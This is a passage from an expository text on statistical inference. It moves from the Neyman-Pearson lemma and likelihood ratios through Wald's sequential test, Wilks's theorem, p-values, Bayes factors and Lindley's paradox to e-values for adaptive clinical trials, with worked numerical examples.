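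2. Each remaining result in R has a ratio of at least *c*, so together they have a probability of at least *cq* if H is true.
3. Each remaining result in S has a ratio below *c*, so together they have a probability of at most *cq* if H is true.

R therefore has at least as much power as S. In the example, *c* is 8 and *q* is 5%, so A and B must account for at least 40% of sick people and C for at most 40%.

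If the limit were 3%, the doctor could treat everyone with A but not everyone with B. The most powerful rule would then be to treat everyone with A and toss a coin to decide whether to treat each patient with B, which would treat 36% of sick people. Few doctors would do this, but the lemma requires such rules when test results are discrete.

Neyman and Pearson also showed that the lemma can improve on common practice. Suppose an engineer takes five measurements of an object of known length to check whether an instrument's errors have become twice as large. The likelihood ratio depends on how far the measurements spread around the true length, though it may seem natural to calculate their spread around their own average. With α = 0.01, a test that uses the true length misses the problem 42% of the time, compared with 49% for a test that uses the average.

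Sometimes one rule is best against a range of rival hypotheses. If the true average of a normally distributed quantity is either zero or higher, the best rule is to reject zero when the sample average is high enough. For a given α, the cut-off is the same whichever higher value is the alternative. If the true average could also be below zero, no single rule is best against every rival hypothesis.

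### A decision rule is not a measure of evidence

Suppose researchers summarise a drug trial in a number *z*, which is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 0 if the drug does nothing (K) and 2.49 if the drug works as well as they hope (H). They reject K if *z* is at least 1.645, which gives α = 0.05 and power of 0.80. The likelihood ratio for an exact value of *z* is

P(z|H) / P(z|K) = exp(2.49z − 3.09)

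where exp is the exponential function and the bars compare the heights of the two normal curves at *z*.

| z | Decision | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Do not reject K | 0.55 |
| 1.50 | Do not reject K | 1.9 |
| 1.645 | Reject K | 2.7 |
| 2.00 | Reject K | 6.6 |
| 2.36 | Reject K | 16 |
| 3.00 | Reject K | 79 |

A reader who learns only that the researchers rejected K should use the ratio of 16, which raises the probability of H from 50% to 94%. A reader who learns that *z* was exactly 1.645 should instead use 2.7, which raises it from 50% to 73%. The blood sugar test for diabetes had the same two kinds of ratio, one for knowing only that a result was above the cut-off and one for a result exactly at it.

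Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015), in *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, proved that if K is true, the average likelihood ratio among the results that lead to rejection is power divided by α, which is 16 here. A few very large ratios pull this average up, so in this trial about 82% of the rejections that occur when K is true have a ratio below 16.

Bayarri and colleagues apply this to a trial of an HIV vaccine in Thailand, in which 51 of 8,197 vaccinated people and 74 of 8,198 people given a placebo became infected. The trial had a power of 0.45 and an α of 0.05, so the ratio for "null hypothesis rejected" was 9. They calculated a ratio of 4.0 for the observed *z* of 2.06, averaging over the levels of effectiveness the study team had considered plausible. A *z* at the cut-off would have given a ratio of about 2, and a *z* of 3 about 35.

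A test can even reject K on evidence that favours it. *Frequentstein's Bride* (Mayo, 2017) gives an example in which the cut-off is 1.96, α is 0.025 and the rival hypothesis is a mean of 4.96. The power is 0.999, so the likelihood ratio for the report "rejected" is about 40 in favour of the rival. But a result of exactly 1.96 is closer to K's mean of 0 than to 4.96, and its likelihood ratio favours K by a factor of about 13. Mayo concludes that power divided by α is a bad measure of evidence. This is right when the exact result is available, and researchers seldom have a good reason to withhold it.

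The example is consistent with the lemma, which guarantees the most power for a given α. An α of 0.025 is a poor choice for distinguishing means of 0 and 4.96. Moving the cut-off halfway between them, to 2.48, would reduce α to about 0.007 and still leave a power of more than 99%.

### Choosing the threshold

The lemma does not determine α, and Neyman and Pearson left the balance between the two errors to the investigator. They compared choosing α to deciding how many judges must agree before a court convicts someone, which depends on the punishment and on the danger of releasing a criminal.

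Signal detection theory, which studies how observers distinguish signals from noise, gives an exact answer if the aim is the lowest expected loss. Rohde's formula compares the posterior odds with the relative harm of the two errors. Dividing both sides by the prior odds turns this into a threshold for the likelihood ratio. In the version that Metz and colleagues give for medical images, the best rule is to reject K when

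likelihood ratio ≥ [P(K) / P(H)] × [extra cost of a false positive / extra cost of a miss]

Each extra cost is the cost of the error minus the cost of the correct decision in the same case. On an ROC curve, the right-hand side is the slope at the best cut-off. In the drug trial, the best α therefore varies a great deal:

| Prior probability of H | Costs | Threshold ratio | Best α | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
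| 50% | Equal | 1 | 10.7% | 89% |
| 27% | Equal | 2.7 | 5% | 80% |
| 10% | Equal | 9 | 1.7% | 64% |
| 10% | A miss is 9 times as costly | 1 | 10.7% | 89% |
| 1% | Equal | 99 | 0.1% | 27% |

The usual α of 5% is best only when the priors and losses give a threshold of 2.7. Treating both errors as equally bad can also lead to absurd rules. Metz and colleagues point out that if 5% of patients have a disease, a doctor can be right 95% of the time by calling everyone healthy.

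Geneticists have used prior odds to set α. In 2007 the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium, which was looking for genetic variants linked to diseases, put the prior odds of a link at 1 to 100,000. It assumed a power of 50% and wanted odds of 10 to 1 in favour of any link it announced. It therefore needed a ratio of a million, so α had to be 0.5 divided by a million, or 0.00005%.

The Consortium announced 21 links, and other researchers have since confirmed nearly all of them. The odds of 10 to 1 applied to the rule as a whole. When the Consortium calculated the odds for each link separately, they ranged from 10 to 1 against the link to overwhelming odds in favour of it.

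### Wald's sequential test

A trial with a fixed number of patients can waste effort if the first few results are already decisive. During the Second World War, the economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis were analysts at the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. According to Coleman's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, a problem they encountered there led the mathematician Abraham Wald to develop sequential analysis. He developed it for testing military equipment, according to the encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis*.

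In Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, researchers update the likelihood ratio after each observation. They accept H if the ratio reaches an upper limit, accept K if it falls to a lower one, and otherwise take another observation. The limits are approximately

upper limit = (1 − β) / α = 0.80 / 0.05 = 16

lower limit = β / (1 − α) = 0.20 / 0.95 ≈ 0.21

The upper limit bounds α because every sequence of observations that ends there is at least 16 times as probable under H as under K. The total probability of these sequences is the power under H and α under K, so the power is at least 16 times α. Since power cannot exceed 1, α cannot exceed 1/16, or 6.25%. Similar reasoning for the lower limit keeps β at or below 0.21. The error rates only approximately match the 5% and 20% that the researchers chose, because the ratio usually passes a limit without exactly equaling it.

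Accepting H in this test always requires a likelihood ratio of at least 16, while in the trial with a fixed number of patients a ratio of 2.7 was enough. The decision in this test therefore corresponds much more closely to the strength of the evidence.

The bookbag and poker chip task shows how much effort the test can save. Let H be the hypothesis that the bag is 70% blue and K the hypothesis that it is 70% red. Each blue chip multiplies the ratio by 2.33, and each red chip divides it by the same amount. The ratio first passes 16 when four more blue chips than red have been drawn, and first falls below 0.21 when two more red than blue have been drawn. With these stopping points, α is 2.8% and the power is 82%.

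| | Average number of chips |
|---|---|
| Sequential test, bag mostly red | 4.6 |
| Sequential test, bag mostly blue | 7.3 |
| Fixed number of chips, with error rates at least as low | 13 |

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low as these needs fewer observations on average, whether K or H is true. The theorem concerns averages, so a single run can still take more than 13 chips. It also does not cover a bag with a different mixture. If half the chips were blue, the test would take eight draws on average and then accept either K or H, though both would be false.

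### Ratios of best fits

Before they proved the lemma, Neyman and Pearson had proposed the generalized likelihood ratio for hypotheses that cover a range of values. It compares the best-fitting member of each range. They admitted that they had begun with intuition and did not fully understand the method. They later found that it leads to the most powerful rule in problems where one rule is best against every rival hypothesis, but they could not show a similar result for other problems.

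To use this ratio as a test, researchers need to know how large it tends to be when K is true. Wilks (1938), in *The Large-Sample Distribution of the Likelihood Ratio for Testing Composite Hypotheses*, supplied a general answer. Suppose K is a special case of a wider model, obtained by fixing some of the model's parameters (its adjustable quantities). Wilks's theorem concerns the statistic

2 × ln (highest likelihood in the wider model / highest likelihood under K)

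where ln is the natural logarithm. If K is true, the sample is large and certain technical conditions hold, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution. That is the distribution of a sum of squared independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number of variables in the sum is the number of parameters that K fixes.

In Royall's example, a treatment succeeded in 9 of 17 patients. Let K be the hypothesis that the success rate is 20%, and let the wider model allow any rate. The best-fitting rate, 53%, makes the results 91 times as probable as K does, so the likelihood-ratio statistic is 2 × ln 91, or about 9.0. Because K fixes one parameter, a researcher compares this statistic with a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom, which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. Since 9.0 is greater than 3.84, a researcher with an α of 5% rejects K.

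The approximation is fairly good even for 17 patients. Researchers who used the cut-off of 3.84 would reject K if there were no successes or at least seven. If the true rate is 20%, this happens 6.0% of the time, slightly more often than the intended 5%.

The ratio of 91 is not the kind of number a doctor can multiply by prior odds. To see why, suppose only two patients receive a treatment, and K is that the success rate is 50%:

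| Results | Best-fitting rate | Likelihood of that rate | Likelihood of K | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 100% | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Success, failure | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Failure, success | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Failure, failure | 0% | 1 | 0.25 | 4 |

The probabilities that a hypothesis assigns to all possible results must add up to 1, as they do for K. The likelihoods of the best-fitting rates add up to 2.5 because each row uses a different hypothesis, chosen after the result is known. So the numerator of the ratio is not the probability of the evidence under any one hypothesis. With a diagnostic test, by contrast, investigators estimate sensitivity before the new patient's result arrives and do not change it to fit that result.

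The ratio therefore can never fall below 1, so it can never favour K. If K is true, the ratio averages 2.5 in this example. By contrast, Turing showed that a genuine likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis averages 1. In the HIV vaccine trial, the best-fitting level of effectiveness gives a ratio of 8.35, about twice the 4.0 that Bayarri and colleagues calculated using the study team's assumptions.

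The exaggeration grows with the number of parameters. This table uses Wilks's approximation to show the ratio that a researcher needs in order to reject K with an α of 5%, and the median ratio when K is true:

| Parameters that K fixes | Ratio needed to reject K | Median ratio if K is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.0 |
| 5 | About 250 | 8.8 |
| 10 | About 9,400 | 107 |

If K fixes ten parameters and is true, the ratio of best fits will be above 107 about half the time, whereas a likelihood ratio of 107 from a diagnostic test would be very strong evidence. The likelihood ratio test allows for this by requiring a higher ratio when there are more parameters to fit.

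## Significance levels, Bayes factors and e-values as strengths of evidence

Most published tests come with a p-value, which many readers take as a measure of how strong the evidence is. Karl Pearson introduced p-values in 1900, and R. A. Fisher made them popular in the 1920s. A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis K is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed.

Suppose 100 patients take a drug, and researchers measure how far each patient's blood pressure falls. The changes have a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, so their average has a standard error of 1 mmHg. K is the hypothesis that the drug's average effect is exactly zero. If the average fall is 1.96 mmHg, then *z*, the distance from zero in standard errors, is 1.96. When K is true, *z* is at least this far from zero in either direction 5% of the time, so the p-value is 0.05.

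Goodman describes how medical researchers combined the p-value with Neyman and Pearson's tests. They set the error rates α and β before the study, but afterwards they treat the p-value as a graded measure of evidence and consider the tested hypothesis, K, unlikely if the p-value is below α.

A p-value of 0.05 does not mean that K has a probability of 5%, although *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis* (Berger and Sellke, 1987) reports that most nonspecialists read it that way. Their mistake resembles that of the doctors who confused a test's sensitivity with the probability of disease. A more modest claim is that smaller p-values represent stronger evidence. *A practical solution to the pervasive problems of p values* (Wagenmakers, 2007) holds that this claim requires, at a minimum, that equal p-values represent equal evidence.

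### Results that nobody observed

The p-value includes the probability of results more extreme than the one observed. The statistician Harold Jeffreys thought this absurd, since researchers could then reject a hypothesis because it "has not predicted something that has not happened".

A story by John Pratt, retold by Chugg and colleagues, shows how oddly a p-value can depend on readings that never occurred. An engineer measures the voltages of some electron tubes, and a statistician calculates a p-value from the readings. The statistician then notices that the voltmeter reads only up to 10. No reading reached 10, but the p-value needs recalculating because the meter would have cut off any higher readings. The engineer replies that she had a second meter for high voltages and would have used it if needed, so the original p-value stands. The next day she discovers that the second meter was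 broken when she took the readings, and the statistician has to recalculate after all.

The likelihood ratio is the same throughout, because the state of the second meter does not affect the probability of the readings the engineer obtained. A defender of p-values can correctly reply that they describe how often a procedure misleads, which does depend on what she would have done. But this supports the p-value as an error rate more than as a measure of what these particular readings show.

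### How strong the evidence behind a p-value can be

Edwards, Lindman and Savage (1963), in *Bayesian statistical inference for psychological research*, compared p-values with likelihood ratios. They asked how strongly a result could count against K when K is compared with the alternative that the result supports most.

If the drug's true effect is *m* standard errors, the likelihood of *m* is proportional to exp(−(z − m)²/2). Under K, *m* is zero, so the likelihood ratio in favour of K is

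P(z|K) / P(z|m) = exp(−z²/2) / exp(−(z − m)²/2)

The denominator is largest when *m* equals *z*, where it is 1, so the ratio cannot be lower than exp(−z²/2). Goodman called this limit the *minimum Bayes factor* in 1999. For a p-value of 0.05 it is about 0.15, so the data favour the best possible alternative by at most 6.8 to 1. For a p-value of 0.01 it is about 0.036, or 28 to 1. If K had a probability of 50% before the blood pressure trial, a p-value of 0.05 could not reduce it below 13%.

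The most favourable alternative is that the drug lowers blood pressure by exactly 1.96 mmHg, which nobody would have proposed before the trial. More realistic alternatives spread their probability over many effects. Pratt (1987), in *Comment*, tabulated the lowest probability that K can have under various restrictions, and those probabilities correspond to the following limits:

| Effects allowed under the alternative | Strongest ratio against K, p = 0.05 | Strongest ratio against K, p = 0.01 |
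|---|---|---|
| Any | 6.8 | 28 |
| As likely to be harmful as beneficial | 3.4 | 14 |
| The same, with small effects at least as likely as large ones | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| A normal distribution centred on zero | 2.1 | 6.5 |

Edwards and colleagues concluded that a *z* of 2 or 3 "may not be evidence against the null hypothesis at all". Few researchers acted on this. About ten years later, *Bayesian Data Analysis of Gambling Preferences* complained that even most self-described Bayesians used Bayes' theorem only as a standard for judging how people process information, not to analyse their own data.

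Berger and Sellke express the result as a frequency, using the example of an astronomer who reviews many past tests of null hypotheses, half of which turned out to be true. Among the tests in which *z* was between 1.96 and 2, at least 22% of the null hypotheses were true if real effects were equally likely in either direction. A true null hypothesis produces a *z* beyond 1.96 only 5% of the time, but the astronomer wants to know how often the null hypothesis is true given such a *z*.

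They attribute the discrepancy to the p-value's inclusion of results more extreme than the one observed. A weighing scale might sometimes stick at 100 and flash a light when it does. The light would mean that the object weighs more than 100, perhaps much more, so it would be stronger evidence of a heavy object than a true reading of 100. A researcher who treats the p-value as evidence reads every result as if the scale had stuck. Likewise, in the drug trial with a cut-off of 1.645, the report "K rejected" was much stronger evidence than a result exactly at the cut-off.

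### What the minimum Bayes factor cannot do

The bound of 6.8 uses an alternative chosen to fit the data, like the pack of 52 aces of diamonds, so it exaggerates the evidence against K. This does not weaken the argument against p-values, because an alternative that researchers fixed in advance cannot be favoured by more than 6.8 to 1.

The bound is much less useful when the p-value is very small. For a p-value of 0.001 it allows a ratio of up to 225, which shows only that strong evidence is possible. Pratt points out that a small lower limit on the support for K does not mean the actual support is close to that limit. Like any ratio of best fits, the bound can also never favour K.

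The conflict largely disappears if K is instead the hypothesis that the drug does not lower blood pressure on average, which covers any increase as well as no effect. Pratt notes that in most problems of this kind the one-sided p-value is close to the posterior probability of K. In the example, both are about 2.5% if the researchers had little prior idea of the effect. The p-value is therefore most misleading when K is a single value with substantial prior probability, as "no effect" often is.

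### Bayes factors and Lindley's paradox

The *Bayes factor* compares composite hypotheses, such as "the drug has some effect", by averaging:

Bayes factor = average likelihood of the effects under H / average likelihood of the effects under K

Each average weights the possible effects by their prior probabilities within that hypothesis. If both hypotheses are simple, there is nothing to average and the Bayes factor is the likelihood ratio. The ratios of 33 and 0.57 in Royall's trial, where 9 of 17 patients recovered, were Bayes factors for two different ranges of success rates. According to *Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995), Jeffreys developed the method in a 1935 paper and in the book *Theory of Probability*.

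The Bayes factor does not depend on how probable H and K are, but it does depend on the prior within each of them. Suppose H gives the drug's average effect a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 10 mmHg. For *n* patients, Berger and Sellke's formula then gives

Bayes factor against K = exp[(z²/2) × n/(n + 1)] / √(n + 1)

In every row of this table *z* is 1.96, and the p-value is 0.05:

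| Patients | Average fall (mmHg) | Bayes factor against K | Probability of K, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.2 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 50 | 2.8 | 0.92 | 52% |
| 100 | 1.96 | 0.67 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 82% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 0.007 | 99.3% |

This is *Lindley's paradox*. With enough patients, a result that leads a standard test to reject K can be strong evidence for K. In a trial of 1,000 patients, an average fall of 0.62 mmHg is nearly two standard errors from zero. But such a small fall is more probable under K than under H, because H put only an 8% chance on a true effect within 1 mmHg of zero. The p-value therefore fails Wagenmakers's requirement if the Bayes factor is a fair measure of the evidence.

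Whether it is fair depends on the prior. Here is the same result, an average fall of 0.62 mmHg in 1,000 patients, with different assumptions about how widely the effects vary under H:

| Standard deviation of effects under H (mmHg) | Bayes factor against K | Probability of K, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1 | 32% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 37% |
| 5 | 0.43 | 70% |
| 10 | 0.22 | 82% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 98% |

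A researcher who chooses a standard deviation of 100 mmHg to be neutral about the size of the effect almost guarantees support for K, because this prior puts most of H's probability on effects no drug could have. Pratt considers this sensitivity to the prior inevitable in testing a single exact value, whatever family of priors one chooses. Researchers can at least report the Bayes factor for several plausible priors. Here those would probably include priors with standard deviations of 1 and 5 mmHg, which lead to opposite conclusions.

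Testing an effect of exactly zero may also be a mistake in a large trial. Berger and Sellke defend testing exactly zero as an approximation to testing whether the effect is negligible, which works when the negligible effects are small compared with the standard error. In the trial with 1,000 patients, the standard error is 0.32 mmHg. A drug with a true effect of 0.3 mmHg would be medically useless, yet the data would often count against an effect of exactly zero.

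### How often a likelihood ratio can mislead

Turing found that the likelihood ratio in favour of a false hypothesis averages 1. The proof is short. Suppose K is a simple hypothesis and is true. To average the ratio, multiply its value for each possible result by the probability of that result under K, then add:

sum of P(E|K) × [P(E|H) / P(E|K)] = sum of P(E|H) ≤ 1

P(E|K) cancels, leaving the probabilities of the different results under H. These add up to 1, or to less than 1 if H allows some results that K rules out.

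When K is true, the probability of a ratio of *k* or more against it is therefore at most 1/*k*. If a ratio of 20 or more had a probability of 6%, those results would contribute at least 20 × 0.06 = 1.2 to the average, and the other results could not bring it back down to 1 because a ratio is never negative. So the probability cannot exceed 5%, whatever the sample size and whatever H is. It is often much lower, such as 0.7% for the two normal distributions in the earlier drug trial, with means of 0 and 2.49.

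The same limit applies to a Bayes factor against a simple K, since an average of probability distributions is itself a probability distribution. It does not apply to the ratio for the best-fitting effect, whose average under K is infinite in the blood pressure example.

The limit also holds if researchers look at the data after every patient, however many there are, and stop as soon as the ratio reaches 20, for the same reason that the upper limit in Wald's test bounds α. Jean Ville proved a more general version of this result in 1939.

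Researchers who check their data repeatedly and stop at the first significant p-value raise their false positive rate. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, simulated a trial with 20 looks at the data and a planned false positive rate of 2.5%. Researchers who stopped at the first p-value below 0.025, or at the first posterior probability above 97.5% that the treatment was better, announced a false success 13% to 15% of the time.

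The second of these rules is Bayesian, and its result in the simulation seems to conflict with a famous claim by Edwards and colleagues that the stopping rule is irrelevant to what the data mean, so a researcher may properly continue until he "runs out of time, money, or patience". The two can be reconciled because the prior used in the simulation gave zero probability to the treatment being exactly as good as the control, which it was. A Bayesian who thought exact equality possible would have given it some prior probability. But a regulator who wants protection against useless drugs cannot rely on every company to do so.

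### Betting against the null hypothesis

An *e-value* is a number calculated from the data that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis K is true. If K covers a range, the average must be at most 1 for every value in the range. An e-value need not be a likelihood ratio, but it limits misleading evidence in the same way. A test that rejects K when the e-value reaches 1/α has a false positive rate of at most α, by the argument already given for likelihood ratios. Statisticians began to study e-values under that name around 2020, and the *e* can stand for "evidence" or "expectation".

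In 2021 Glenn Shafer used a bet to explain e-values. A bookmaker who believes K sells a ticket for $1 that pays the e-value in dollars. If K is true, the buyer cannot expect a profit, so a buyer who turns $1 into $20 either got lucky or found a fault in K. *Axioms for validity* (2026) adds that this interpretation assumes a risk-neutral bookmaker, who judges a bet only by its average payoff.

Sokolova and Sokolov use such a bet for clinical trials. Patients enter in pairs, one receiving the treatment and one the control, and the bettor stakes a fraction of the current money on the treatment. The money grows by that fraction if only the treated patient responds, shrinks by it if only the control patient responds, and stays the same if both or neither do. If the two response rates are equal, a gain and a loss are equally probable, so the bet is fair. This is true whatever the shared response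 rate is, so nobody has to assume a prior for it.

Suppose the researchers expect response rates of 35% with the treatment and 20% without. At those rates, only the treated patient would respond in 28% of pairs, and only the control patient in 13%. The best stake is 37% of the money, so each favourable pair multiplies the money by 1.37 and each unfavourable pair by 0.63. After nine favourable pairs and three unfavourable ones, $1 becomes about $4.20.

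These factors are likelihood ratios. When only one patient in a pair responds, it is the treated patient in about 68% of cases if the researchers are right, and in 50% under K, the hypothesis that the treatment does nothing. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.37. Under K the fraction is 50% whatever the response rate, so the bet turns a composite hypothesis into a simple one.

The stake of 37% is best because it maximises the average growth in the logarithm of the money. This growth is Turing's expected weight of evidence, here 0.12 decibans per pair. A false positive rate of 2.5% requires an e-value of 40, or 16 decibans, so the trial should take about 131 pairs if the researchers are right about the response rates. With an overconfident stake of 90%, the logarithm of the money would fall on average even though the treatment works, because one unfavourable pair would wipe out the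 gains from more than three favourable ones.

When K covers a range of values, the denominator can often use the value that best fits the data, provided the numerator is not fitted to the results it predicts. In Royall's trial, K could be the hypothesis that the success rate is 20% or less. The best-fitting rate within K is 20%, so the ratio of 33, whose numerator averages over all rates above 20%, is an e-value against K. The ratio of 91 is not an e-value, because its numerator uses the rate that best fits the data.

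### Combining studies

E-values from independent studies of the same null hypothesis K can be multiplied. If the first study turns $1 into $5, the bettor can stake all $5 on the second. The second bet is fair whatever happened in the first, so the product also averages at most 1 if K is true. E-values of 5 and 6 give a product of 30, and a third study with an e-value of 0.5 would reduce that to 15.

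This still works when the first result influences the decision to run a second study. Peter Grünwald, Rianne de Heide and Wouter Koolen made that a central aim of their work on e-values. Chugg and colleagues give the example of a trial with 50 patients and a p-value of 0.1. The researchers' boss finds this promising and pays for 30 more patients. Standard methods for combining p-values no longer apply because they assume the second group would have taken part whatever the first results were. Recalculating one p-value from all 80 patients does not help either. Even if the boss changes his mind and cancels the extra patients, the original p-value may be invalid, since a different first result would have led to a larger trial.

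If studies share patients, multiplying their e-values counts some evidence twice, but the average is still a valid e-value. For e-values of 5 and 6, the average is 5.5 and the product is 30. Sokolova and Sokolov also warn that studies rarely test exactly the same claim, because the patients and the definition of success tend to differ between studies.

Researchers can also convert old p-values into e-values. The simplest conversion, 1 divided by the p-value, fails because its average is infinite if K is true. Vladimir Vovk and Ruodu Wang studied conversions that work, one of which divides 1/2 by the square root of the p-value. It turns 0.05 into an e-value of 2.2 and 0.01 into 5, close to the limits of 2.1 and 6.5 that a normal distribution of effects allowed. A converted p-value usually grows much more slowly than an e-value designed for the particular problem.

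The fastest-growing e-value is often a Bayes factor, as *Testing maximum entropy models with e-values* (2025) notes. Researchers may choose any prior for the alternative, but the prior over a composite null hypothesis must then be the one that keeps the Bayes factor's average at or below 1 under every distribution in the null. Most Bayes factors for composite null hypotheses do not meet this condition. Researchers have also begun to use e-values outside medicine. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), for example, uses them to choose settings for machine-learning models that have already been trained.

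### The cost of being able to continue

Using the likelihood ratio as an e-value reduces the power of a trial with a fixed number of patients. In the earlier drug trial, the researchers rejected K when *z* was at least 1.645, which gave an α of 5% and a power of 80%. Requiring a ratio of at least 20 instead raises the cut-off to 2.45 and lowers the power to about 52%. It also lowers the false positive rate to 0.7%, although the design required only 5%. Restoring the power to 80% would take about 75% more patients, even with the best choice of bet.

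An e-value need not lose power. A bettor could buy a ticket that pays $20 if *z* is at least 1.645 and nothing otherwise. Its average payoff under K is exactly 1, and it rejects K as often as the standard test. But the bettor goes bankrupt whenever *z* falls short, even at 1.64, and then has nothing to stake on another study. Bets that keep some money for later have less power.

Sokolova and Sokolov measured this loss of power in a trial with 20 planned looks at the data, at most 200 patients per group, and response rates of 45% and 30%. The e-value test had 72% power, compared with 86% for a group sequential test, which spreads its false positive rate over the planned looks. A single standard test at the end would have had about 88% power. Both methods with repeated looks used about 140 patients per group on average. The group sequential test lost its advantage when the researchers monitored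 the data continuously.

E-values are most attractive when researchers can't say in advance how often they will look at the data or whether they will extend the trial. The US Food and Drug Administration requires adaptive trials to control false positives. E-values do this, but the agency does not mention them in its guidance on such trials, and its reviewers may not know the method.

Another drawback is that the same data can produce very different e-values, depending on the bet. In Royall's trial, a bet on all success rates above 20% gives 33, but a bet only on rates above 80% gives 0.57. Both bets are valid, and the second lost money because the rate was probably near 50%, not because it was 20% or less. A low e-value may therefore just mean that the analyst chose a bad bet. An analyst who tries several bets and reports the most profitable one loses the protection against misleading evidence.
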